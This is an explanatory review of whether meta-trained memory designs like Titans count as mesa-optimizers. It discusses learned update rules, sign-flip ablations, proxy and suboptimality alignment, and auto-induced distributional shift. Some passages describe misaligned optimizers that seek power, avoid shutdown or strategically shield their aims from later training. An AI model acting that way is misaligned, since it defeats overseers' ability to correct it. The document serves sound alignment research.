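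Byrnes thinks that older parts of the human brain steer the neocortex, roughly by giving it new goals. If you try a new food and it tastes wonderful, these older parts have in effect given the neocortex a new goal, and you may start planning trips to a different shop to get more. The steering can also fail, as when someone foresees becoming addicted to a drug and avoids it so that they don't end up with a goal they don't want.

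Byrnes argues that people who write the inner algorithm can't simply write its goal too, because the learner forms its concepts from experience. An engineer who wants it to make paperclips has no "paperclip" variable to refer to when the program starts.

Byrnes considers steered optimizers at least as likely a route to general AI as a search over algorithms, mainly because long episodes make such a search slow. The outer search has to run each inner learner to score it, so if a learner needs years of experience to become competent, each score takes years, as it does in evolution. Titans was trained on 4,000-token sequences, which reflects the same constraint on a smaller scale. A steered system could learn over one very long run, with its designers correcting it along the way.

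Titans fits this description in some respects. Its frozen slow weights act a little like a steering layer, because they process each token and determine what a hand-written learner stores and how strongly. But training produced those weights by the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Byrnes allows for such combinations and gives the brain as an example, since evolution found its steering parts. The larger difference is that the memory in Titans does not plan or act. Byrnes uses "optimizer" only for systems that at least sometimes use foresight to pursue goals, which excludes this memory.

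### Objectives about the world

A third view is that the danger of an optimizer depends on what it optimizes for, not on how it originated. A program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)² searches for a number that scores well on an explicit objective, but it isn't dangerous. The usual concerns about a misaligned optimizer, such as that it will try to gain power or avoid being shut down, apply to systems that rate their options by what would happen in the world. The memory in Titans rates its contents by how well they reproduce some vectors, so on this view those concerns don't apply to it.

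One objection is that if only systems that consider what will happen in the world counted as optimizers, ordinary training by gradient descent on a text-prediction loss wouldn't count. This is a good reason not to redefine the word, but it doesn't weaken the point about danger. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree with that point, since they are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push coherently toward an unsafe objective.

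On this view, the single-layer result in the synthetic experiments shows that gradient descent can find an internal optimizer, at least a very simple one. This answers one doubt about the 2019 paper, that gradient descent would never find an internal optimizer because simpler solutions would always suffice. The experiments do not show that training tends to produce optimizers with goals in the world, because fitting a matrix to a sequence requires no such goals.

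Of the five designs, the meta-trained agent could most plausibly have an objective about the world, because its outer loop rewards it for what happens in an environment. Its internal workings are also the least understood. It could be combined with the Titans design by training a Titans-style model as an agent. The model's memory would still minimize squared error, but the outer loop would select the memory's targets for their effect on reward.

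## Does the inner loop pursue the loss written into it?

The memory in Titans follows the gradient of a squared error, but this does not show what its updates accomplish in a trained model. Designers of such memories have mostly assumed that the inner loop stores key-value pairs for queries to retrieve later. If so, a memory that fits its pairs more closely should make a better model. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* and got several results that seem to contradict it.

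Liu and colleagues studied two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaCT, which updates a small network after each large chunk of input, usually 2,048 tokens or more. Liu and colleagues used a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller LaCT model that takes images of a scene from two camera positions and renders it from other positions. ViTTT is an image classifier from *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025).

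### Improving and worsening the fit

In one test, Liu and colleagues ran the inner loop of trained LaCT models for more gradient steps than in training. The inner loss fell, as expected, but the language model's predictions and the generated images both got steadily worse.

The earlier one-number memory shows how this can happen. Its target was 6 so that one update would bring it to the correct answer of 3. A second update moves it to 4.5, which lowers the inner loss from 9 to 2.25 but raises the prediction error from 0 to 2.25.

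Extra steps do harm here because training prepared the memory for only one step. Liu and colleagues also attribute their result to a mismatch between training and use. When Han and colleagues trained new models with more passes of inner learning, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9 percent with one pass to 79.1 with two and 79.2 with three. With four passes, training broke down.

In a more drastic test, Liu and colleagues made the inner loop perform gradient ascent on its loss instead of descent. They trained these models from scratch, so the slow weights could adapt. They also trained models that read the memory with keys in place of queries, which should break any system that depends on lookup.

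| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier: accuracy in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Ascent consistently made the inner loss worse, yet two of the three scores improved slightly. The paper reports one score per version, so the small differences may be noise. But if the models had depended on a close fit between keys and values, ascent should have caused a large drop in the scores.

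Tandon and colleagues had already dropped the queries from a similar key-value layer and used the memory's output for the key instead, and the loss rose only from 2.818 to 2.819. However, both language models also have attention layers that handle nearby text with ordinary queries. In Tandon and colleagues' experiment, attention covered the whole text, and a model without the memory had a loss only 0.009 higher. When a memory contributes so little, a serious fault in it would be hard to detect. The model that draws new views is a better test because its attention covers one image at a time, so only the memory can carry information between views.

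Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained new-view model and found that they formed largely separate groups. The memory is therefore trained on one kind of input and read with another, which they take as further evidence against retrieval. They did not make the same plot for an ordinary attention layer, so it is unclear how unusual this separation is.

### Why the sign can stop mattering

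The ascent result depends heavily on which inner loss a model uses. LaCT and the tested version of ViTTT both use the negative dot product of the memory's output and the value, so descent increases the dot product. For a one-number memory M, this loss is −M × key × value. With a key and a value of 1 and a step size of 0.5, each update adds 0.5 to M under descent and subtracts 0.5 under ascent. But if training also changes the value to −1, ascent adds 0.5 again. The outer loop can therefore cancel the switch to ascent exactly by training the model to produce negated values.

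With squared error, the same trick works only for the first update. In the table, every memory starts at 0 and the step size for squared error is 0.25.

| Update | Dot product: descent, value 1 | Dot product: ascent, value −1 | Squared error: descent, value 1 | Squared error: ascent, value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 2.375 |

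When the key is 1, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (M − value). Negating the value flips the sign of the value term but not the M term. Under descent, the M term slows M down as it approaches the target. Under ascent, it speeds M up, and the distance from the target of −1 grows by half at every update.

In LaCT's language model, the memory shares its values with an attention layer, so negating them would disturb the attention too. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves that under a dot-product loss, the flip from descent to ascent can also be canceled by reversing the signs of the starting weights in the memory's final layer and of the projection that reads its output. This works if the final layer has no bias term (a constant added to its output) and the projection serves only the memory. Hu notes that training may not find this solution, but because it exists,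 equal scores under ascent and descent can't show that a memory stores nothing. Hu also found that the ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses only one of the memory's two parts, while the other still descends.

None of the models in the ascent test used squared error, so the result is little direct evidence about Titans. Titans also has a forgetting gate, which could undo some of the damage. If α is 1 at every token, the old M disappears and only the new change remains. For the ascending memory with a value of −1, that change is 0.5 × (old M + 1). Starting from 0, M goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, exactly as under descent. A larger memory couldn't match descent this closely, because forgetting shrinks everything it holds, while the correction is needed mainly for the current key.

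### Memories trained with squared error

Hu ran a similar test on the test-time training layers of 2024, which use a form of squared error. The main experiment changed the updates of two trained language models while they read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, and kept all the slow weights the same.

| Inner update during use | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
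|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without subtracting the memory's own output | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No update | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

These models clearly depend on their inner loops and on the direction of the updates. But reversing the sign in a finished model differs from Liu and colleagues' test because the slow weights have no chance to adapt. Hu therefore also trained a small squared-error memory from scratch to sort inputs into eight classes. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 79.5 percent with gradient descent and 70.4 percent with gradient ascent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The sign matters under squared error, but the outer loop can still make good use of an inner loop that increases its loss. The experiment was so small that it is hard to say how large the gap would be in a language model.

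Perhaps more surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that removing the subtraction of what the memory already returns raised perplexity by only about 3 percent. This subtraction distinguishes squared error from a dot product and lets a delta-rule memory replace an old association with a new one. The test may understate its importance, since Hu cleared the memory every 2,048 tokens and did not include passages designed to contradict earlier ones. The remaining gradient also still depended on the memory's contents, though less directly.

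In these layers, training also affects how much the memory corrects its own errors. The layer rescales the memory's output to a standard average and spread before comparing it with the target. At the start of training, this rescaling cancels almost all of the self-correcting part of the gradient. That part can grow only after training has given different entries of the output different scales. In the three trained models Hu measured, its average size was 25 to 32 percent of the full gradient's. Two models with the same squared-error loss in their code could therefore correct themselves to very different degrees.

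### Rewriting the memory as linear attention

Liu and colleagues argue that these memories are better understood as linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. In their theorem, the hidden layers of the memory's network turn an input x into a row of features, φ(x), and the final layer multiplies those features by a matrix W.

When the inner loop takes a gradient step for a key k, the change to W is the product of two things. One is the key's features, φ(k). The other is a vector g, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's output, multiplied by minus the step size. So

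new W = W + φ(k)ᵀg

The model then reads the memory with a query q. If φ′ stands for the hidden layers after their own update, the result is

output = φ′(q)W + (φ′(q) · φ(k)) × g

The second term is g scaled by the similarity between the query and the key, as in linear attention with g as the value. After many tokens, the output is the sum of a term for the starting weights and one such term for each token. Momentum changes only how much each g counts. This result requires a linear final layer with no bias and one gradient step per input, but the loss can be any differentiable function of the memory's output.

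Rewriting a memory as attention can hide what it is doing. For example, suppose a one-number memory with no hidden layers starts at 0 and is trained on half the squared error with a step size of 0.25. The first key is 1 and its value is 4, so g is 1 and M becomes 1. The second key is 2 and its value is 1. The memory returns 2 for this key, which is 1 too high, so g is −0.25 and M becomes 1 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0.5. A query of 2 now returns 1, the correct value. The attention formula gives the same answer, because multiplying the query by the two keys gives 2 and 4, and 2 × 1 + 4 × (−0.25) = 1.

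The second token's value was 1, but the attention formula uses −0.25 because g already includes a correction for what the memory held. Each update reduced the squared error on the pair the memory had just read. Since the theorem holds for almost any loss, it can't show that a memory fails to pursue the one it has. The comparison with linear attention is also loose when the hidden layers learn, because a token's features then depend on everything the memory has read so far, not only on the layer's input at that token as in ordinary linear attention.

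One can also read the equivalence in the other direction. In *Nested Learning*, which came out before Liu and colleagues' paper, Behrouz and colleagues describe linear attention itself as an inner loop that trains a memory by gradient descent. They don't seem to have published a direct reply to Liu and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues' ablations are better evidence for their view than the theorem is. Updating only the memory's final layer improved the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. They then removed other components, including the hidden layers, the learned step sizes and momentum, until only plain linear attention remained, with a perplexity of 16.80. Image quality in the new-view task fell from 25.94 to 25.73 decibels, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.54 percent. Much of what designers had added to improve memorization therefore helped little in these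 models. That may not be true of Titans, where removing momentum or shrinking the memory to a single matrix made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that LaCT worked better with hidden layers.

### A written loss and a functional objective

A memory's written loss is the formula whose gradient drives its updates. This differs from its functional objective, which is the result that training has shaped those updates to produce. *Universal Test-Time Training* explains that in LaCT-style models, the written loss determines each change to the memory, while the outer loop's loss trains the model to make those changes useful later.

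An inner loop can compute something useful without reducing the loss written into it at all. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), a delta-rule memory can work out whether a string contains an odd number of ones if the model can double its usual maximum step size. Suppose M starts at 1, and each 1 in the string gives the memory a key of 1 and a value of 0. The loss is half the squared error, so a step size of 2 changes M to M − 2M, or −M. At each 0 in the string, the step size is 0 and M stays the same. After the string 1, 0, 1, 1, M is −1, which indicates an odd number of ones. The memory gets the right answer only because each gradient step overshoots the target of 0 by the same amount, so after three steps the error is as large as it was at the start.

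The formula still matters, partly because the outer loop trains the model through it. Han and colleagues compared five inner losses in image classifiers. Squared error reached 79.2 percent accuracy and the dot product 78.9, but absolute error reached only 76.5. Because the gradient of the absolute error does not depend on the error's size, targets of 3 and 3.1 lead to the same update when the memory returns 0. The meta-gradient then carries almost no information about which target would be better, so W_V learns very little.

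After training, nothing in the inner loop of Titans or LaCT measures how good the next-token predictions are. When Liu and colleagues ran extra steps, the memory's written loss kept falling but the predictions got worse. Training had tuned the keys, values and step sizes so that a certain number of steps on the written loss would improve the predictions. The memory kept following the same formula when the number of steps changed, which does not support the conclusion that a finished model's memory has next-token prediction as its goal.

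So even if we count Titans as a mesa-optimizer, we can't identify its mesa-objective from the line of code that defines the loss. This weakens the simple argument that Titans must be misaligned because its inner loss differs from its meta-training target. It also makes a harmless-looking loss formula less reassuring, because we can learn little from it about how the updates affect the model's behavior.

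### Titans, Hope and end-to-end training

Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and Atlas, which they say meet the theorem's conditions, but they tested neither because no implementation was available. They excluded end-to-end methods and put *Nested Learning* in that group, although Tandon and colleagues class it with the key-value designs. Each label fits part of Hope, since its self-modifying memories use a key-value loss and its slower blocks can learn from next-token prediction.

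Hope would be a harder case for the sign-flip argument. Its memories generate their own targets by processing v, so negating v doesn't necessarily negate the target. The memory that produces v would also learn by ascent, so a value that has the right sign at the start of a document might later lose it. The outer loop might still adapt, but the results from LaCT and ViTTT give little reason to expect that it would.

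In end-to-end test-time training, the targets come from the text, so the model has no learned values to negate. The written loss is also much closer to the functional objective, because both concern next-token prediction. Ascent on the written loss would work only if the outer loop found weights for which getting worse at predicting the text just read made the model better at predicting what comes next.

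## Can a learned update rule go wrong outside its training conditions?

The outer loop selects an update rule by how well the model predicts after a limited number of updates on a limited range of data. Many different rules can do equally well on that measure but may behave very differently after more updates or on other data, and nothing in the meta-training target favors the rule people would want.

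### Rules that earn the same score

In an earlier example, good predictions required the one-number memory to return 3 after one update, and any step size s and target w with 2sw = 3 achieved this. The table shows what happens when five such rules run for more updates, with the same pair arriving each time.

| Step size | Target | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
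| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.99 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 3 | −1.5 | 5.25 | −68 |

An outer loop that scores only the first update gives these rules the same score. Scoring the second update too would leave only the rule in the top row. In a real model, with millions of slow weights and varied text, a longer test also narrows the choice, but more than one rule will remain.

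The rule with a target of 6 gets the right answer only because its step is too small to reach the target. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "suboptimality alignment" for a similar case in mesa-optimizers, where the system has the wrong objective but some limitation keeps its behavior good. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop if it learned otherwise. A system that keeps learning during use has more chances to overcome such a limitation.

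A longer test doesn't help if the training data never separate two aims. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the outer loop rewards an agent when the lamp is lit. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will behave identically. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability. They argue that most mesa-optimizers that score well will have the wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit the same data. But this argument only counts the possible objectives and doesn't show how often gradient descent finds each one.

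### A rule that learns whatever is repeated

A mesa-optimizer can have the wrong objective by pursuing a proxy, something that correlated with the outer loop's objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment. For example, a cleaning robot might maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. That works well when the only dirt it can find is on the floor, but a robot that finds a potted plant could also vacuum up the soil.

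An update rule could also acquire a proxy. Suppose an outer loop trains a model with a Titans-style memory to read sets of documents and answer questions about them, and scores the answers for accuracy. In the training documents, true claims recur, while most false ones are errors that appear only once. The outer loop might then find a rule that changes the memory slightly when a claim first appears and more when it recurs.

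Suppose a memory holds one number, with 1 standing for the true claim and −1 for the false one. The key is 1, the memory starts at 0, and the step size is 0.05 for a new claim and 0.25 for a repeated one. If the true claim appears three times and then the false one appears once by mistake, the memory goes to 0.1, 0.55 and 0.775, then falls to about 0.60, which is still closer to 1 than to −1. If the documents instead contain a false rumor three times and then one correction, the memory ends at about −0.60, and the model gives the wrong answer even though the rule has worked exactly as it did in training.

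In Hubinger and colleagues' general account, a proxy works when some common cause raises both the proxy and the real objective. Here that cause is the truth of a claim, which leads writers to repeat the claim and makes it worth storing. But writers repeat rumors for reasons other than truth. The outer loop might still favor the proxy because noticing a repeat takes far less computation than checking a claim. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about people. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than responding to pain.

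This example is hypothetical and uses the term a little loosely, because the memory still minimizes squared error and the proxy is in the gate that sets the step size. It also assumes that the outer loop scores accuracy. If the meta-training target were next-token prediction, remembering a rumor would be correct, since a text that has repeated it three times will probably repeat it again. The fault would then lie in the target that people chose, not in a gap between the target and the rule.

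### Quick gains that cost later

A short meta-training horizon can also favor a rule that does well early and badly later. Suppose a learner adjusts two numbers, x and y, to minimize x²/2 + y²/40, which is steep in x and shallow in y. The learner starts with x at 0, its best value, and y at 10. The gradient for x includes random noise with a variance of 1, much as a network's gradient varies with the examples it sees.

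| Step size | Average loss after 1 update | Average loss after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.50 |
| 1 for 80 updates, then 0.1 | 2.76 | 0.03 |

A small step size lowers the loss immediately by keeping the noise in x down, but it slows progress in y, where most of the loss is. An outer loop that evaluated the loss after only one update would choose a step size of 0.1 over 1, and after 100 updates the learner's loss would be higher than if it had used 1.

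Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect in a similar problem with 1,000 dimensions. A schedule of step sizes and momentum that minimized the loss one update ahead ended with a loss of 63.86, while a schedule tuned for the loss after 250 updates ended with 4.25. The bias arises only with both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. Without noise, the one-update schedule matched the 250-update one.

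Wu and colleagues then had an outer loop tune the step sizes for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the network's training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned over 100 steps than with the one tuned over all 20,000. The gap in classification errors was smaller. They expected most rules trained over short horizons to fail when run for much longer, except on tasks such as learning from a few examples, where the rule runs no longer in use than in training. A Titans memory also avoids this bias when it reads 4,000 tokens, the length it was trained on. If it reads many more, its learned step sizes and forgetting rates may no longer be suitable.

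### Do newer learned rules transfer?

Later work has shown that a learned rule can sometimes keep working on training runs far longer than those it was meta-trained on. Most of this work studies learned optimizers, small networks that compute the weight changes for training other networks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained one on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, using four simple tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps and outperformed AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer. It also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

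However, users set Celo2's step size and its schedule, and a fixed formula rescales every update, so the outer loop mainly determines its direction. Moudgil and colleagues thus left users to choose the quantity that the outer loop had set so badly in the 2018 experiments. VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, by contrast tunes itself. Its meta-training took 4,000 months of processor time, compared with 4.5 hours for Celo2, and used runs of up to 200,000 steps, but VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. A long horizon is therefore not enough if the new task differs too much in other ways.

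In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) changed how the outer loop trains an optimizer but kept the optimizer's design the same. Most meta-training runs resume from a saved later state instead of starting afresh. The learned optimizer also begins by imitating a hand-designed one, and the outer loop gradually removes this guidance. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two kinds of ImageNet classifier after 50,000 steps. The simple optimizer is a three-layer network with no fixed rescaling of its updates.

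| Optimizer | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Simple optimizer, standard meta-training | 32.1 | 65.3 |
| Simple optimizer, new method | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Celo2, standard meta-training | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Celo2, new method | 76.4 | 76.1 |

The jump from 32.1 to 75.2 shows how much a rule's behavior on long runs can depend on its meta-training. But Huang and colleagues found that imitation alone helped a lot, while resuming from later states without imitation made meta-training unstable, so the longer horizon explains only part of the gain. Celo2 needed the new method much less, probably because its hand-written parts already ruled out many bad updates.

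In reinforcement learning, learned update rules that stay close to hand-designed ones often transfer better. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rules stored in neural networks with rules that a language model proposed as code, starting from a known algorithm. One of the network rules, an optimizer called OPEN, did well in the games used for meta-training. In new environments, it did worse than the language model's proposal, which was little more than a version of Adam, a common hand-designed optimizer. OPEN had overfit to a few games even though its outer loop scored it over an agent's entire training, which can take tens of thousands of steps.

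This comparison somewhat favored the proposed rule, because Goldie and colleagues tuned its step size for each environment. They also meta-trained each rule only once. In a version of OPEN without its own memory, the language model couldn't make good use of the many inputs, and its proposals failed badly even in familiar environments.

Language models with fixed-size memories are closer to Titans, and they have a similar problem when a text is longer than those in training. According to *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), they fail because their memories reach states that never came up in training. The models could handle longer texts after about 100 training steps, or 0.02 percent of the original training, in which some sequences started with the memory left over from a different text. Afterwards, the range of memory states barely changed as the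 text went on. Some failures on long inputs therefore seem to need little training to fix, but a model can keep predicting well without retaining an early instruction.

### Forgetting that training did not penalize

A clearer case of a gap in the target comes from Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*. They used the self-referential weight matrix, which changes itself as it reads. The model saw 75 labeled images from one task, with five classes, and then 75 from a second task. The first version of the meta-training target had two parts:

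error on task A after learning A + error on task B after learning A and B

This sum doesn't depend on whether the model still remembers task A after learning task B. When one task used handwritten characters and the other used photographs, models trained this way fell to about 20 percent accuracy on task A after learning task B, no better than guessing. The researchers then added a third term to the sum, the error on task A after learning both tasks.

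The next table compares the two versions on datasets not used to meta-train either one. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Without the third part | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, after learning MNIST | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, after learning MNIST and then CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| MNIST, after learning MNIST and then CIFAR-10 | 43.7 | 81.5 |

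The models differ by only a few points in the first two rows, which correspond to what the original target measured, but by almost 38 points in the third, which it did not measure. When the target included the third part, learning CIFAR-10 even improved the model's performance on MNIST.

Irie and colleagues found that when the outer loop ignored retention, models consistently drifted toward forgetting, rather than some forgetting and others not. In one run, the model first became able to learn tasks from the character dataset, and its retention of them improved as well. After about 2,800 training steps, it also became able to learn from photographs, and its retention of characters began to get worse. They suggest that rules that overwrite old knowledge are easier to find than rules that protect it. An outer loop may therefore produce consistently bad results on a property it doesn't measure,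 because it favors rules that are easier to find.

The remedy also had limits. After four tasks in sequence, the model trained to retain two still scored 64.3 percent on the first, compared with 24.6 without the third part. But it scored lower on the newest task, with 31.2 percent compared with 36.1. Another model, trained on sequences of five tasks, averaged 92.3 percent over five tasks, 82.0 over ten and 67.6 over twenty. In a different test, a model meta-trained with five examples per class dropped from 74.6 to 65.5 percent when it received fifteen, because its update rule was fitted to the smaller number.

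Adding the third part was easy because the researchers knew what they wanted the model to retain and could test it. The target needs three parts for two tasks, six for three, and 210 for twenty. A developer of a general assistant would also have to think of the properties that matter over a long deployment, such as keeping a user's early instructions, and build training sequences that test them.

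### Does the evolution analogy apply?

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an evocative analogy for mesa-optimization, though they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced brains that pursue food, status and company, and some people choose not to have children.

One reply is that evolution's process was unusual and that AI developers have no reason to copy it. Evolution adjusts the genome once per generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates between those adjustments, without any correction from evolution, and most of what it has learned disappears at death. Ordinary AI training has no such gap, because gradient descent changes the model directly. On this view, developers would reproduce evolution's result only if they built an obvious inner learner whose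 loss left out what people value, ran vastly more inner steps than outer ones, and left the inner learner unsupervised.

Meta-trained designs have an obvious inner learner. In Titans, this learner's loss depends on keys and values, not on anything people care about. But the numbers involved in training are very different from those in evolution.

| Learner | Inner updates per outer step |
|---|---|
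| Celo2 | 50 |
| Self-referential matrix learning two tasks | 150 |
| Titans, on a 4,000-token sequence | about 4,000 |
| Human brain, rough estimate | 1.2 billion |

Deployment changes this comparison because the inner loop can continue for as long as the operator allows after the outer loop has stopped. A Titans-style memory that processed 50 tokens a second without a reset would pass 1.2 billion updates in about nine months, which is 300,000 times the length of its training sequences. A token's update in Titans is hardly equivalent to an update in a brain, so the match in numbers means little by itself. But the example does show that a small ratio in training doesn't limit how long the learner can run unsupervised afterwards. Models that reset their memory after each session, as current ones normally do, stay much closer to their training conditions.

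Another part of the reply makes the analogy fit these designs better. According to the reply, modern humans are not like a trained model facing unfamiliar inputs, because each person is a new learner trained by the modern world from birth. That does distinguish humans from an ordinary network with frozen weights. But a Titans memory also starts afresh, from settings that an outer loop selected, and then learns from whatever it is given. If those settings suit only the environment in which they were selected, the memory can go wrong elsewhere in much the way the analogy suggests.

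Other differences between evolution and AI training still support the reply. Animals could not learn from a direct measure of reproductive success during their lifetimes, so they evolved proxies such as hunger and pain. AI developers can often train on the quantity they want, and end-to-end test-time training uses next-token error in both the inner and outer loops. Operators can also inspect a memory, reset it or resume outer training whenever they choose. The analogy therefore has some force for a learner that runs for months without a reset or a check, but much less for other learners. The argument from underdetermination doesn't depend on this analogy, since update rules with equal training scores can diverge after a single extra update.

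### Failure or a different aim?

A learned update rule can work badly outside its training conditions. It can also remain competent but steer toward a different outcome, as the maze agent does when it navigates skillfully to red objects. The second failure matters more for the mesa-optimization concern.

In most of the failures in these experiments, the learner did its task badly without becoming good at something else. The step sizes tuned over 100 steps slowed learning almost to a halt, VeLO failed on large models, and the recurrent language models predicted worse on long texts.

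In-context forgetting is harder to classify, because the self-referential matrix kept learning new tasks, which its target rewarded, while it lost old ones. Still, the simplest explanation is that training never gave it a way to protect old knowledge. The forgetting would suggest an aim only if the matrix did something like erase old tasks by a different route when the usual one was blocked, and the researchers did not test for this.

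The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting a learner with a different aim. They mostly measured how well a learner did on the intended task, and a low score could mean either that it was failing or that it was succeeding at something unmeasured. The maze example reveals the agent's aim only because the new maze contains red objects for it to find.

The loss network that Bechtle and colleagues trained for the MountainCar task comes closest to demonstrating a preference that survives in a learned rule. The researchers deliberately added that preference, which was for backing up to gather speed. None of these experiments has produced a harmful preference of this kind by accident.

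## Could a learner steer its own later updates?

A learner that keeps running affects what it will learn from next. In end-to-end test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on text it has just written, and an agent's actions change what it observes afterwards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift.

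Such shifts are common, and some are welcome. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, and so changes its own future data. Other shifts cause unintended harm. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that rated patients with asthma at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so if doctors had relied on the rating and treated them less, the rating would have become wrong.

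We can call a learner's influence on its later updates incidental if its outputs merely happen to change its later inputs, selected if training favored the learner because of that effect, and strategic if the learner acts to protect an aim from later updates. For example, a news recommender might bore some readers until they leave, which would be incidental influence. If its owner keeps whichever version predicts clicks best, the surviving versions may be ones that drive away unpredictable readers, which would be selected influence. A strategic recommender would choose articles so that its next round of training left its aim unchanged. The readership alone might not be enough to distinguish the three cases.

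### An outer loop that rewards a worse prediction

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behavior would improve the learner's score, and revealed if training would lead a capable learner to that behavior more often than chance. Incentives can be present without being revealed. For example, a classifier could improve its test score by memorizing the test set, but developers hide this incentive by withholding the test set from training.

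Their first experiment is a prediction problem with no input. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 at the next step. The learner can therefore make its future task easier by making a worse prediction now. In the table, both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, and the error is the sum of the two squared errors.

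| Predictions | Average error at the first step | Average error at each later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and just over 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Gradient descent on the current error responds only to the extra 0.25 and pulls the second prediction back to 0. On its own, it almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of inner steps, the loop replaces the weights and settings of the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the step size. With this outer loop and a large population, learners often predicted more than 0.5, although the loss was the same as before.

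In the second experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The agent's learning algorithm counted only the immediate reward, so the researchers wanted the agent to defect, and without an outer loop it nearly always did. With population-based training as the outer loop, agents often cooperated, especially in large populations (the largest had 1,000 learners) and when the outer loop acted after few inner steps.

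Part of the explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if the outer loop summed rewards over more than one step.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it ran after every step. Suppose five learners cooperate and earn 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. Soon both are defecting after defecting on the previous step, which earns −0.5, and copies of the cooperators replace them. Selection favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

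An algorithm can pick up the same correlation without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, again counting only the immediate reward. It settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. None of these results came from a strategy. In the population-based training runs, an agent's whole policy was one adjustable number, which could hardly have represented a plan.

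### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each user would click on, and put one at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increased a user's interest in its topic. Users became more or less loyal to the service depending on whether the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 learners with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

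With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Faster learning alone doesn't explain the greater change, because above 60 percent accuracy, learners with the outer loop had caused more change than equally accurate learners without it, though at lower accuracies they had caused less. The simulation guaranteed that any recommender would change its users to some extent, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can strengthen the effect.

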